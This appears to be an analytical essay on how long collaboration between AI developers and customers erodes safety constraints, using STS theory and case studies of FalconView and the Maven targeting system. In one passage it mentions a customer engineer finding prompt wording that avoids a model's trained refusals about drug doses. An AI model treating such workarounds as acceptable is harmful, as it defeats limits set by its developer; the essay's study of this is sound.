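# How close work between AI developers and their customers changes what AI systems are optimized for

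## Background: specifications, safety constraints and customers who help to build

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly build and adjust them with the organisations that buy them. A developer may place its own engineers inside a ministry or a bank, let the customer's staff write the tests that each new version must pass, train a model further on the customer's records, or negotiate the rules of use clause by clause. This is a form of co-design, in which the people who will use a system help decide what it does. Developers also set safety constraints, which limit how a system behaves or what anyone may do with it. Co-design raises the question of whether these constraints still hold after a long collaboration with a customer who keeps asking for changes.

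A hypothetical insurer buys an assistant for its medical claims department. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. Before launch, the developer sets some limits. A human reviewer must approve every rejection, the assistant can't give advice on medicines, and it can read only the claims database. The insurer then asks for a few changes every week. It wants shorter summaries. It also wants fewer refusals, where the model declines a request as it was trained to, when reviewers ask about drug doses, because many claims depend on doses. Later it asks to give the assistant access to pharmacy records and to let reviewers approve rejections in batches on Fridays. Each request comes with a sensible reason, and most take an afternoon to grant. After a year, the insurer's system differs in dozens of ways from the one the developer's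 safety staff approved, and quite possibly nobody has ever compared the two.

Judging that year requires distinguishing the specification from the optimization target, because the two can differ. The specification states what the assistant should and should not do, and it may be written in advance or only implied by the tests. The optimization target is the measure the developer actually uses to compare and improve versions. The insurer's specification may require accurate decisions under human review, but if the team picks each week's version by how many claims a reviewer clears in an hour, the target is claims per hour.

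### How a customer changes a system

The quickest way to change how an AI system behaves is configuration. Someone writes a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before every request), connects the model to tools such as a database or an email account, and sets permissions for what the model may do with them. None of this alters the model itself, and anyone with access can undo it in minutes. Changes accumulate because they are so easy to make, and hardly anyone holds a safety review for one more sentence in a prompt. Permissions deserve more scrutiny than wording, because access to pharmacy records lets the assistant reveal information it previously had no access to, while a new instruction about the length of summaries changes the style of its answers.

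Customers also influence what a system is optimized for through tests and product priorities. An evaluation suite is a fixed set of test tasks and scoring rules used to compare versions of a system. If the insurer provides two hundred old claims, each with the decision it considers right, and the developer keeps whichever version matches the most decisions, the developer is optimizing for the insurer's past judgments, including the bad ones. If no test covers a safety constraint, the system can get worse at following it without any score falling. Complaints have a similar effect because they determine what the engineers fix next, and a fix made for one customer may end up in the product that everyone gets.

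Training, unlike editing a prompt, changes the model's weights, the many millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. In fine-tuning, the developer or the customer trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as the insurer's own letters. The developer can also turn users' reactions, such as thumbs up and thumbs down or accepted and discarded drafts, into a numerical reward and train the model to produce outputs that score higher. An engineer can read an edited prompt to see what is different, but nobody can read the weights that way, so testing is the only way to find out what else the training changed.

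Lawyers for the developer and the customer agree on contract terms, which set the permitted uses, who may inspect the logs and whether the developer may suspend the service. These terms don't change the software, but amending one clause can matter more than a year of prompt editing.

When a developer rejects a customer's request, the customer can sometimes get a similar result another way. For example, if the developer declines to train the model to stop refusing questions about drug doses, an engineer at the insurer may find a prompt wording that seldom triggers those refusals.

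### Where a limit can sit

Safety constraints are also found in several places. Some are trained into the model, like the refusals about medicines. Others are deployment controls, the software and procedures around the model, such as filters that scan requests and answers, restrictions on who can log in, and steps that require a person's approval. Others are in a usage policy, the developer's published or negotiated rules on what customers may do with a model. A constraint can also be a term in one customer's contract, with remedies if the customer breaks it. Contracts often incorporate the usage policy by reference, but a developer can usually change its general policy alone, whereas changing a negotiated term requires the customer's agreement.

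The Friday batches show why it matters where a constraint is applied. When a reviewer can approve fifty rejections with one click, the insurer still complies with the contract's requirement for human approval, and the model still labels each rejection as a recommendation. But the deployment control has weakened because the reviewer no longer has to pause to read. Conversely, the developer could agree in writing to allow answers about doses, but if nobody retrained the model, reviewers would keep getting refusals. A report that "the constraint held" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it held in the contract, the model or the deployment controls.

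Safety constraints also fail in different ways depending on whether they are trained into the model or written into a contract. A trained refusal works without anyone monitoring the system, but it is imprecise, because the model often cannot distinguish a claims reviewer from a member of the public. A contract can make that distinction exactly, but it depends on somebody noticing a breach. If the system runs on the customer's own closed network, the developer may have no way to detect one.

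### Negotiated change, drift and correction

Erosion is the weakening in practice of a constraint that the developer started with, and it happens in two ways. In negotiated change, someone with the authority to relax the constraint considers it and decides to do so, and the decision has a date and a name attached. An example is the insurer getting access to pharmacy records through a signed amendment after a privacy review. Drift is erosion that nobody decided on, produced by many small adjustments, as when a product manager files the Friday batches under interface improvements.

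Negotiation does not guarantee safety. The insurer and the developer can knowingly agree on something that harms the people whose claims they process, and those people have no part in the negotiation. But negotiating does mean that someone can be made to give reasons for what was agreed.

Loosening a limit sometimes corrects a badly drawn constraint rather than eroding safety. For example, a limit on discussing doses that was written for the general public protects no one when it stops a model from helping a professional check a prescription. To distinguish correction from erosion, one can ask which harm the limit was meant to prevent and whether removing it has made that harm more likely. This is difficult because customers who want a constraint removed will nearly always describe it as badly drawn, and they will often be right.

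### Four ideas from the study of earlier technologies

Engineers and their customers were changing each other's plans long before companies sold language models. Researchers in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how technologies and the organisations around them shape each other, have named several of the ways this happens.

#### Configuring the user

Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist, presented the idea of "configuring the user" at a workshop in 1990 and published it in Law's essay collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991). Configuring the user means defining who the user is and setting constraints on what that user is likely to do. Woolgar spent eighteen months as an assistant project manager at a firm that made microcomputers, mainly for schools, and watched it test a new machine on users. One of them, Ruth, could not plug in a printer and blamed her own stupidity,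 until the testers realised they had given her a cable for an older model.

Throughout the trials, the testers kept checking whether their subjects were behaving as real users would, and nudged them when they were not. The firm also put warning labels on the hardware saying that breaking a seal would void the warranty, so both the hardware and the terms of sale limited what users could do. This predicts that in close iteration a developer can consult its users constantly and still keep control, because it chooses whom to ask and decides which reactions count. Some of what later looks like customer demand will be the developer's own idea of the customer.

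That prediction needs amending where developers and users are in continuous contact. *Reconfiguring the user*, an ethnographic study of Rapid Application Development, a way of building software with users involved from start to finish, found that designers configure users and are themselves configured by users and by their own organisations. It also found that the boundary between the two groups was fluid. If so, then after a year of weekly changes it may be hard to say who designed the insurer's assistant, which is one form of what ethicists and lawyers call the problem of many hands. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams use Woolgar's paper to show why STS should pay more attention to its methods, and they want researchers to replace "snap shot" studies with linked studies of the same technology. Linked studies are better suited to detecting drift, which takes months, than a usability trial that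 covers only a few days.

#### Script

Designers make assumptions about the tastes, skills and motives of future users and build them into an object's technical details. The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich, in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992), called the result a "script", which lays down roles as a film script does. Her example was a solar lighting kit that a French government agency promoted for poorer countries but that proved barely usable in Africa. The wires had a fixed length and non-standard plugs, replacement batteries were sold only in the capital, and the installer forbade owners to call a local electrician.

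Each of those choices had a good reason. Longer wires would have reduced performance, and the odd plugs kept people from damaging the equipment. The designers left out a separate wall switch because people might tamper with it, so the only switch was on the lamp itself, where owners often could not reach it. These were safety constraints of a sort, meant to protect the kit from its users. Akrich also noticed that the manufacturers had negotiated with the agency that paid for the kits and the governments that received them, but not with the households that would live with the lamps.

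Close iteration should therefore change a script in favour of whoever takes part in it. The insurer's claims department takes part, but the patient who gets the rejection letter is left out, as the household with the lamp was. Akrich's method also suggests that the most important limits may be hard to see from the designer's office. She had not thought the plugs were important before she left Paris.

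#### Mutual orientation

In *The Closed World* (1996), a history of Cold War computing, the historian Paul Edwards used the term "mutual orientation" for the way engineers and their military sponsors gradually steer each other's goals. His main example is Whirlwind, a computer that Jay Forrester's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began in 1944 as a flight-simulator controller for the US Navy. Edwards retold the story with two veterans of the project in a public lecture, *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998). When the Navy's research office tired of the cost, Forrester already had a fifteen-year plan for military computing, and he went looking for new sponsors. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the Air Force took up Whirlwind and made it the basis of SAGE, a continental air-defence network that cost billions of dollars.

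Edwards calls relations between the agencies and the researchers "by no means one-sided" and adds that civilians pushed for military uses more often than military planners did, in passages of his book read out on a programmer's podcast (The Cache Flush, *The Closed World*, 2023). The Air Force had not even expected to need a continental air defence, since its doctrine was to destroy enemy bombers before they took off. Mutual orientation therefore predicts that close work will change a system's purpose as well as its details, and that the push for this change may well come from a developer who needs a sponsor.

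Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) found something similar in AI research. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, they searched 7,187 documents from calls for research proposals that the US Department of Defense issued between 2007 and 2023, and read a selection closely. They describe a "mutual enlistment" in which the calls steer academics towards military problems, while new techniques appear in the calls soon after academics take an interest in them. In calls from 2017 and 2018, the department complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind today's language models, and in several it barred the method outright. By 2020 and 2021 the department had relaxed its standard. It presented machine learning as the inevitable future, while still conceding that small disturbances could defeat it and that it came with few guarantees of behaviour. The calls record what a funder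 hoped to get, so they cannot show what anyone went on to build.

#### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced this phrase in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It describes how departures from a norm, such as a safety rule, become routine in an organisation. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA engineers treated a recurring problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, with an extra layer of putty, and the agency came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept coming back. In January 1986 engineers warned about launching in the cold but lacked the data to convince managers that it was unsafe. Challenger broke apart soon after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

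The people involved need not have felt that they were breaking a rule. Vaughan told an interviewer for Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that behaviour that looks deviant from outside "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation". The pattern continued after the Challenger disaster. Vaughan (2015) added a preface to a new edition of *The Challenger Launch Decision* about the shuttle Columbia, which was lost in 2003 after a similar decision process.

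In close iteration, developers and customers can be expected to treat each uneventful week as evidence for the exception granted the week before. Three months of Friday batches without a complaint will make the batches look safe, even if the patients whose claims the insurer wrongly rejected never appealed. Over time, the burden of proof also shifts from showing that a change is safe to showing that it is dangerous, and it falls on the people who want to stop, as it did on the eve of the Challenger launch. An AI system produces far more outcomes to inspect than a shuttle programme, which should make the process easier to catch, provided somebody samples the outcomes and still has the original standard to compare them with.

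### What distance costs

Good evidence also supports the opposing expectation, that developers who keep away from users write bad specifications. Akrich's lighting kit supports this view at least as well as it supports any worry about customers, because its designers had too little contact with the villagers. At the computer firm Woolgar studied, a technical writer asked the marketing department who the target customers were and found that it had no list. Staff told a story about a school that had left its computer in the box for up to four months because everyone was afraid of it. The firm wanted to test the machine on beginners, but secrecy ruled out students from the local college, so it used mostly its own people, including two night-shift factory workers, a technical writer and Woolgar himself. The economist Eric von Hippel built a theory of innovation on users who modify or invent the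 products they need.

The firm's engineers had a reasonable reply. One of them told Woolgar that users know only what is already on sale and will ask for new combinations of it. Users also want incompatible things. It was easy to write a tight specification for secondary-school teachers, but the firm also wanted to sell to universities, businesses and government offices, so it had to look for what their needs had in common. Later scholars named this kind of work generification.

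Distance from customers also leads to bad safety constraints. A developer that has never watched a claims reviewer at work will guess where the risks are, and may well block questions about doses while leaving batch approval unrestricted. An engineer who sits in the claims department for a week would probably spot both mistakes, but would also hear every day, from likeable people with a backlog, how much the approval step slows them down. The two expectations are compatible because close contact with a customer increases both what a developer knows and the pressure it is under. Which effect is stronger in a given project is an empirical question that the theories do not settle. All four ideas come from close studies of particular cases, which can show how something happens but are poor evidence of how often it does.

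### Four questions for every case

Cases as far apart as a pilot's mission planner and a consumer chatbot become comparable if one puts the same questions to each.

1. What did developer and customer optimize for, at the start and later on? The answer lies in the measure they used to choose between versions, which may appear nowhere in the specification.
2. Which constraint moved or held, and where did it sit: in trained behaviour, deployment controls, usage policy or contract?
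3. Who decided? It may have been the developer, the customer or both together, and in a case of drift it was nobody.
4. What record did they leave? Woolgar's firm spent about six person-weeks on its usability trials and never wrote up the results in final form. When a test user stumbled over a diagram on page 34 of the guide, word reached a technical writer, who redrew it for the next draft. For a diagram that is perfectly adequate. If a change to a safety limit travels by the same route, nobody can establish afterwards whether anyone decided on it.

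## FalconView: mission-planning software designed by its pilots

FalconView is a program that displays maps on a personal computer so that military aircrew can plan their flights. It contains no machine learning, but its users have long decided what it should do. Pilots in the Air National Guard, a part-time reserve of the US Air Force, ordered it in 1993 from a few engineers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the university's non-profit applied research arm. Meanwhile, the Air Force was paying for a much bigger planning system built from written requirements. *War Upon the Map* (Lindsay, 2006) reconstructs the story from documents and interviews with people who had worked on both systems. Lindsay, a political scientist who had used FalconView as a naval officer, later reworked the study for the journal *Technology and Culture* (2010) and for his book *Information Technology and Military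 Power* (2020).

### One aircraft, one laptop

During the Gulf War of 1991, planning a combat mission took at least six to eight hours, often with paper charts and grease pencils. The Air Force had a computer for the job, but it was the size of a refrigerator and took four people to lift. Many squadrons had none, and the others had one for two dozen jets. After the war, the Air Force began work on a successor, the Air Force Mission Support System (AFMSS), which had to serve fighters, bombers, tankers, transport aircraft and special operations. It ran on Unix, an operating system that engineers then preferred for heavy graphics but that required expensive machines.

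Major Robert Sandford, an F-16 pilot on the Guard's headquarters staff, expected his squadrons to wait years for a system too bulky to take on deployment. He obtained unallocated year-end money and looked for engineers who would put digital maps on a laptop. Most told him personal computers were too slow. Sandford answered that they would be fast enough by the time somebody had written the software.

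John Pyles at Georgia Tech agreed to try, and recruited two graduate students. Their contract, worth about $475,000, described the product as "simulation" software, which let the Guard use an existing Army contract instead of waiting for a new one. Pyles's managers thought six months was too short for a finished product, so they had him promise only a "beta", or working prototype. The team completed it in January 1994, and F-16 crews had a tested version that June.

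Sandford set the priorities, joined the arguments about the interface and sometimes wrote working code to show what he meant. He was still flying regularly, so he ran into the planning problems himself. He and Pyles kept other kinds of aircraft out of the first version, on the principle "do only 80%, but do it perfect". Writing from the developer's side in *Department Of Defense Usage of FalconView*, Bailey calls the Guard's requirements "very general" and credits the engineers and the mission planners with filling them in together.

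Because the specification was so thin, the way FalconView was funded largely determined what it was optimized for. The project had no guaranteed budget. Most contributions were under $200,000 and came from whichever part of the military wanted a new feature, and every three months or so Pyles phoned one of the pilots to warn that the team was about to run out of work. A version succeeded if some unit liked it enough to pay for the next one. The AFMSS contractors, by contrast, could keep lucrative contracts by responding to formal requirements, no matter how much the squadrons disliked the product.

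FalconView spread quickly. Lindsay puts the number of users at about 13,000 by 1997, although one of his footnotes gives the same figure as Georgia Tech's estimate for 2000. Government staff could copy the program freely, so nobody had an accurate count. In 1997, frustration with AFMSS peaked at a meeting of Air Force generals in the Pentagon. The AFMSS director lost the job, and AFMSS had to adopt FalconView and its companion flight-planning software. Georgia Tech, FalconView's developer, later publicised one user's estimate that the time needed to plan a mission had fallen from four and a half hours to twenty minutes. This is an anecdote, but something like it must have been true for the program to spread as it did. By its twentieth anniversary, FalconView had about 80,000 users, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *The Bird's Eye* (2014).

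### What a requirement leaves out

Eric von Hippel's theory of user innovation explains much of this. Von Hippel expects whoever stands to gain most from an innovation to develop it. A manufacturer gains only once it can see a market, and before that someone has to tell it what to build, which is expensive. Much of a pilot's knowledge of planning is tacit, meaning the pilot can use it but would struggle to write it down. To turn it into a requirement, someone has to question the pilot, draft a document, negotiate it with every other interested office and then check the contractor's work against it. By then the need may have changed. When these transaction costs are high and the tools for building the product are cheap, users will build it themselves.

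Von Hippel calls the first to do so lead users, people who meet a need before most others and benefit at once from solving it. They tend to give their inventions away, because doing so earns them a reputation and other users send back improvements. Military aviation had such people well before FalconView. In 1981 two Air Force captains, Jake Thorn and Jerry Fleming, were writing flight-planning software on a hobbyist's computer. Two years later they and a colleague produced FPLAN, and the officers' wives typed in each navigation-data update before the disks went out by post. Formal requirements, meanwhile, came from staff officers several levels above the squadrons and at least one posting away from them.

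In 1998 the services began work on the Joint Mission Planning System (JMPS), a formal replacement for FalconView meant to reproduce the existing software on a sounder architecture within eighteen months. Northrop Grumman won the contract the next year with an initial budget of $50 million. The acquisition offices had concluded from FalconView's success that they had been buying software for the wrong kind of computer. In a roundtable on the 2020 book, introduced by Grossman in *Book Review*, the computer scientist Susan Landau argues that the bureaucracy failed to see FalconView's real innovation, a development process built around its users.

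The offices missed how users needed to share data. FalconView saved each overlay, such as a route or a set of enemy positions drawn over the map, as a small file that people could open and email like any other document. US Marines spread across several ships had been flying annotated maps between them by helicopter, and could now transmit the files instead. JMPS kept the same information in a database server, and sharing it took a complicated sequence of mouse clicks. John Bennett, a Marine Corps pilot who had promoted FalconView in the Navy, summed up the official attitude for Lindsay: users had asked for transportability and had got it, so "the requirement has been met". This was an opponent's caricature, and no JMPS engineer is recorded as saying it, but it shows how an inspector could mark the requirement as met without learning how the Marines shared their maps.

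JMPS still had no certified operational version in early 2006, six years after the planned date. Lindsay expected it to cost well over $1 billion in its first decade, compared with about $20 million for all versions of FalconView combined. That comparison unfairly favours FalconView, because JMPS had to serve the aircraft of every service, the newest fighters could not fly without it, and FalconView's ageing code could not have done everything the services wanted. Thorn, who ran JMPS until 2002, is a better guide because he had worked on both projects. He thought the whole job should have cost about $200 million if done FalconView's way. JMPS eventually reached the squadrons, and Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Human Factors Research Helps Accelerate Mission Planning* describes a later project to simplify its screens with help from Navy and Marine aviators.

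Even with close contact, one group of users can misunderstand another as thoroughly as any contractor does. The test centre that produced FalconView's companion software worked mainly with fighter pilots. When it began making tools for transport crews, it went back to the clumsy conventions of the old Unix machines. Captain Scott Stephenson, a transport navigator, then spent more than a thousand hours at home writing what Lindsay calls a workaround of the workaround, a program to show what crews like his needed.

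### Rules that gave way

The US military requires configuration managers to test and certify the software on its computers. They are supposed to keep out malicious or badly written programs and make sure that different systems work together. Certification also shifts responsibility for the risk from the local manager to the agency that approved the software. FalconView's supporters got around this control on deployment in several ways.

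Bennett mailed hundreds of discs to "beta users" in the Navy and Marine Corps before anyone there had certified the program. Network managers complained that they would delete it from one squadron computer and come back to find it on several more. Bennett also ghost-wrote glowing evaluations for units to send to the Navy's headquarters staff, so the Navy judged FalconView partly on evidence written by its chief advocate. He bypassed the certification rule deliberately, though he had no authority to waive it. By the time the Navy approved an official distribution channel in 1998, copies had already spread widely.

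The video game Doom is a better example of drift. Someone on the Georgia Tech team put a copy on the disc with version 1.0, and it stayed there for three years. Then an intelligence officer phoned to say he was having trouble installing FalconView because his security managers had pointed out that Doom lacked accreditation. The game apparently did no damage, but normalization of deviance also begins this way, when people break a rule and nothing goes wrong.

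Other users technically followed the rule. After the attacks of September 2001, Lieutenant Colonel Paul Hastert wanted to bring intelligence data into FalconView at an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia. He saw little chance of getting an unauthorised program onto the network. The managers had already approved Microsoft Office, so he wrote the program in Office's scripting language and hid it in a Word document. During Operation Anaconda, a battle in Afghanistan, Hastert changed this tool almost daily, far faster than the 90-day cycle of the Maven Smart System, a later targeting program. An officer who used it told Lindsay that it "literally saved lives countless times". It may have, but a script inside a document can be as faulty or malicious as any other program, and hiding this one avoided inspection without making it any safer.

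Lindsay is not neutral here, because he helped improve a similar tool called Quiver. Quiver passed as an Access database, and the Navy's technology command disliked it but could not forbid it.

Removing another limit was much less dangerous. The managers of AFMSS demanded that FalconView have no feature for marking enemy threats on a map, because their own system treated that function as classified. The next version had the feature anyway. Only the locations of the threats needed protecting, and the drawing tool contained none. A user who marked real threats on a classified computer produced a classified file, but the program itself could stay unclassified. The secrets were as safe as before, so the change counts as correcting a badly drawn constraint.

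The most serious criticism of FalconView was that it depended on a few people. In 1998 the Air Force centre that ran AFMSS, the rival system, commissioned a study from Carnegie Mellon University. The reviewers found FalconView well designed but advised against making it the official system, because it relied too heavily on particular personalities to be sustainable. They had a point, since the program's survival depended on a handful of officers "shaking trees" for money. But they were working for the centre that ran its rival, and Lindsay's source for the study is an interview with Thorn, not the document itself.

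FalconView's supporters replied that so many squadrons would not have chosen an unreliable program. They also complained about funding. Joe Webster, the reserve officer who managed FalconView after Sandford, knew that it needed rebuilding and estimated the cost at a few million dollars, but all the new development money went to JMPS. The judgment that FalconView could not last therefore risked becoming self-fulfilling. The three original developers left Georgia Tech in 2000.

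The first half of the reply is weak, because a program's popularity doesn't show whether it has the hidden faults that certification exists to catch, and Landau lists security among FalconView's weaknesses. Later events support the second half better. FalconView survived the departures, and four more certified versions were fielded while JMPS had none. In 2003 Georgia Tech won a contract to adapt FalconView's mapping engine for use inside JMPS. By 2014 Pyles was leading the work again, and the plan was for JMPS to plug into FalconView. But by then FalconView had official funding, and Bailey mentions help desks open around the clock. FalconView lasted partly because it gained the kind of institutional support that the reviewers had found missing.

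Keeping a useful program out of the cockpit can also lead to deaths. In April 1996 an Air Force passenger jet hit the ground on its approach to Dubrovnik, Croatia, killing the US commerce secretary, Ron Brown, and the 34 others aboard. According to Lindsay, Air Force investigators thought that FalconView's moving map, which shows an aircraft's position as it flies, might have prevented the crash. The citation nearest to this claim is a slide presentation by Bailey, one of the developers, so it calls for some caution. The Air Force evidently took the idea seriously, because later that year it made FalconView mandatory on aircraft carrying distinguished visitors.

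### When somebody else pays for the mistake

Transport crews could try out unfinished software with a fairly clear conscience because their navigators planned their own flights. As one navigator told Lindsay, "if they screwed up it was their wings anyway". This justification doesn't apply when the people adapting a system are not the ones harmed by its errors.

From 2007 to 2008 Lindsay served as a reservist at the headquarters of a special operations task force in Anbar province in western Iraq. Navy SEALs, the Navy's commandos, dominated the unit. In six months it carried out more than 200 raids and took more than 300 prisoners. Its staff constantly improvised their own tools out of PowerPoint, Excel and FalconView. In *Target Practice*, Lindsay (2017) argued that this work reinforced the unit's preference for raids and left it unable to tell whether the raids were doing any good.

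His explanation rests on "data friction", a term he took from Paul Edwards's work on climate science. It means the time, energy and attention people spend collecting, checking, storing and moving data. Friction arises wherever incompatible formats or groups with different habits meet. In Anbar it slowed the work and also shaped the unit's priorities, because the staff put their limited effort into whatever was obstructing the next raid. Each repair made raids easier to arrange but often created another private format, which made every other use of the data harder.

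For example, analysts saved interesting clips of drone footage in folders named after the target they were watching, with no index by place. Someone planning a raid on that target could find the clips, but anyone who later wanted to know about the neighbourhood had almost no chance of finding them. The SEALs who ran informants often discussed local politics with them, but the reports dealt narrowly with suspects. The unit's file server held over a million files, and half of each day's new ones were duplicates.

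The spreadsheet that tracked missions had no column for the target's name and held little about results, though nobody had set out to prevent evaluation. To find out how often raids caught their targets, an officer would have had to negotiate access with each office, learn its private codes and reformat the records by hand. The officer would have had to repeat this work whenever new raids added records.

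These tools served their immediate users well. Analysts could assemble a case against a suspect, and the SEALs got raids they could carry out safely. Friction was lowest in planning the raid itself, where a mistake would wound one of their own. A raid on the wrong house hurt an Iraqi family, and if a humiliated relative later joined the insurgents, some other American unit might suffer for it months afterwards. The coalition's priorities in Anbar had already shifted to political stability and reconstruction, and angry families were a serious problem for both. Lindsay suspects that the raids had little effect on the insurgency. The top names on the target list at the start of the deployment were still there at the end.

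The software did not create the SEALs' preference for raids. They had trained for raids for eighteen months before deploying, and they had more prestige than the technicians who handled the data. The unit could also choose its missions independently of the much larger Marine force responsible for the province. Lindsay says this autonomy was the core of a problem that technology enabled and amplified. An earlier study, *Information friction* (Lindsay 2011), compared the unit with Britain's air defences in 1940 and similarly found that an organisation with far simpler technology could perform better.

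Lindsay had a stake in Iraq too, because his job was to coordinate work with the local tribes, which was the alternative to raiding. He acknowledges that this shaped his criticism. He also had no way to measure how the raids affected the province's politics. Derek Reveron, another reviewer in the roundtable that Grossman introduces, asks whether the unit failed or was just doing its part alongside the Marines and others. He also asks why military strategy was not at fault if raids suited Anbar so badly. That objection has some force, since commanders above the unit had left it free to pick its missions. Better-kept spreadsheets would have let those commanders check what the unit was achieving, but would not have taken that freedom away.

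## The Maven Smart System: targeting software revised with soldiers every 90 days

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the program that US forces use to study a battlefield, choose targets and order strikes. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, developed it in constant contact with soldiers, much as Georgia Tech developed FalconView with pilots. Unlike FalconView, MSS relies on machine learning, which can lose accuracy even if nobody changes the code. Its mistakes also seldom harm the people who use it, and in this respect it is more like the spreadsheets in Anbar than a navigator's own flight plan.

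### From a white dot to a list of targets

MSS grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts review drone video with computers. Cameras over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more footage than analysts could watch, and some was never viewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence colonel who conceived the project, needed something to show his superiors. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The model was crude, but it impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year.

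The story of the white dot comes from *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of reporter Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). The project's budget is secret, and for years the Pentagon has not had to answer freedom-of-information requests about it. The public history therefore depends heavily on Manson's hundreds of interviews and on what insiders were willing to tell her.

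Cukor's team met Work's deadline by sending its algorithms to Somalia, partly because a failure there would upset few people, as Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The algorithms did fail at first. The software assessed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it labelled everything it could. The analysts soon stopped using it. The project then sent out someone who knew the job of watching drone video, and who in effect became free labour for the analysts. This person persuaded them to try again and to adjust how the detections looked. They had to choose, for example, between an outlined box and a solid blob, which might hide whatever a man was carrying on his shoulder. An engineer in California could easily have missed why that mattered. During one live raid, an algorithm spotted a person in the bushes whom none of the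 human screeners had seen. Even so, Kraus reports that more than half of the detections were wrong.

Early users saw these detections in the video software they already had. Cukor wanted one display for all the intelligence, and in 2018 he asked Palantir to build it. The company was reluctant because it wanted to analyse data, not just build displays, but it developed a prototype over about six months in competition with others. Manson thinks Cukor always expected Palantir to win. Some people accused him of favouring the company, which he denies, and she understands that nobody upheld the accusation.

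In 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, began testing MSS for targeting. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to send the Ukrainians "points of interest", a euphemism for possible targets that avoided suggesting the United States had joined the war. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

### The 90-day cycle

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the best description of how the corps and the companies worked together. Under an agreement with the corps, Probasco and colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one of the development exercises. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which had helped with early work on the Maven platform, was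 also a partner. The study is therefore well informed but close to its subject, and its stated purpose was to collect lessons from a success.

The method is a version of what commercial programmers call DevSecOps, a continuous loop of development, security checks and operation. Each round takes 90 days.

1. Officers set goals for the round instead of fixed requirements. The main one was Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who was responsible for AI in the corps's "fires", the military word for artillery, missiles and bombs. A flexible research contract, which supplied about 70% of the money, allowed him to do this.
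2. ECS Federal, a contractor that acted as the integrator, found companies for the work and dropped others. Sometimes two or more companies got the same task and competed.
3. The companies wrote or improved their software, while a separate firm, the MORSE Corporation, tested and evaluated it continuously.
4. Soldiers used the new version in an exercise, often one of a series called Scarlet Dragon. They practised the whole sequence of finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, discarding any that were not lawful, ranking the rest, assigning them to a unit and firing. They began with simple simulations and finished with live rounds against practice targets.
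5. The developers took the soldiers' feedback, released a version for use and started again. The officers could change how the unit worked at the same time.

Engineers from the companies sat beside the soldiers during exercises, taught them the system and noted what annoyed them. Palantir's engineers also went abroad with the corps on several deployments, and the company sells the same arrangement to businesses. Probasco credits the engineers' contact with soldiers for the parts of MSS that commanders praise most, such as an interface that is quick to learn and a workflow that fits the corps's existing procedures.

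Maven resembled FalconView, but with official support. Cukor had the deputy secretary's backing, at least 21 companies under contract and an outside tester. Some of the companies still worked at a loss or before signing a contract. Cukor's team also got around rules, as FalconView's developers had. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor would not have his team break the law but was less concerned about breaking policy.

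### Twenty people and a thousand decisions

General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged O'Callaghan and Cukor by how efficiently the unit could find and strike targets, not by whether the platform met milestones. Probasco considers this important to the project's success because it left the team free to change direction. It also guarded against the box-ticking that troubled FalconView's official replacement. But it meant that the system was optimized for targeting efficiency.

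With roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which drew on more than 2,000 staff. Many officers consider that cell the most efficient in US military history. Army leaders then hoped that, in an hour, units using MSS could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" to strike or dismiss a target.

The saving in staff is so large that counting them differently probably wouldn't erase it. But the corps achieved it in exercises against practice targets, with the correct answers set beforehand. Neither figure covers wrongly chosen targets, lawful targets that the cell missed, or civilians nearby, or shows whether hitting the targets would have helped the corps win. Probasco left details of the system's performance out of the study because the system was in operational use, so the Army may well have such numbers. But the published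 case for MSS is almost entirely about speed and staffing.

The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is harder to assess because nobody has published a definition of "high-quality". If the 20 people shared the work equally and each decided alone, each would face a decision every 72 seconds. One officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" Even if 99 percent of the decisions were right, which would be extraordinary, the group would make ten mistakes an hour.

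The few published accuracy figures are less favourable than the efficiency figures. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), in Air Force Times, cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In those data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for a system that changes constantly, and they cover only object labelling, an early step towards a strike. Writers at CSIS think MSS can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour because people still check its labels. However, they give no error rates, and people check less when they have 72 seconds rather than an hour.

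### What the soldiers caught, and what changed around them

Close contact did protect accuracy in some ways. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed. Although it still worked, they told the developers, who quickly improved it for a range of conditions. A developer who waited for a yearly evaluation would have left the weaker version running for months. When operators saw other algorithms losing accuracy, they switched them off, which Probasco calls justified scepticism.

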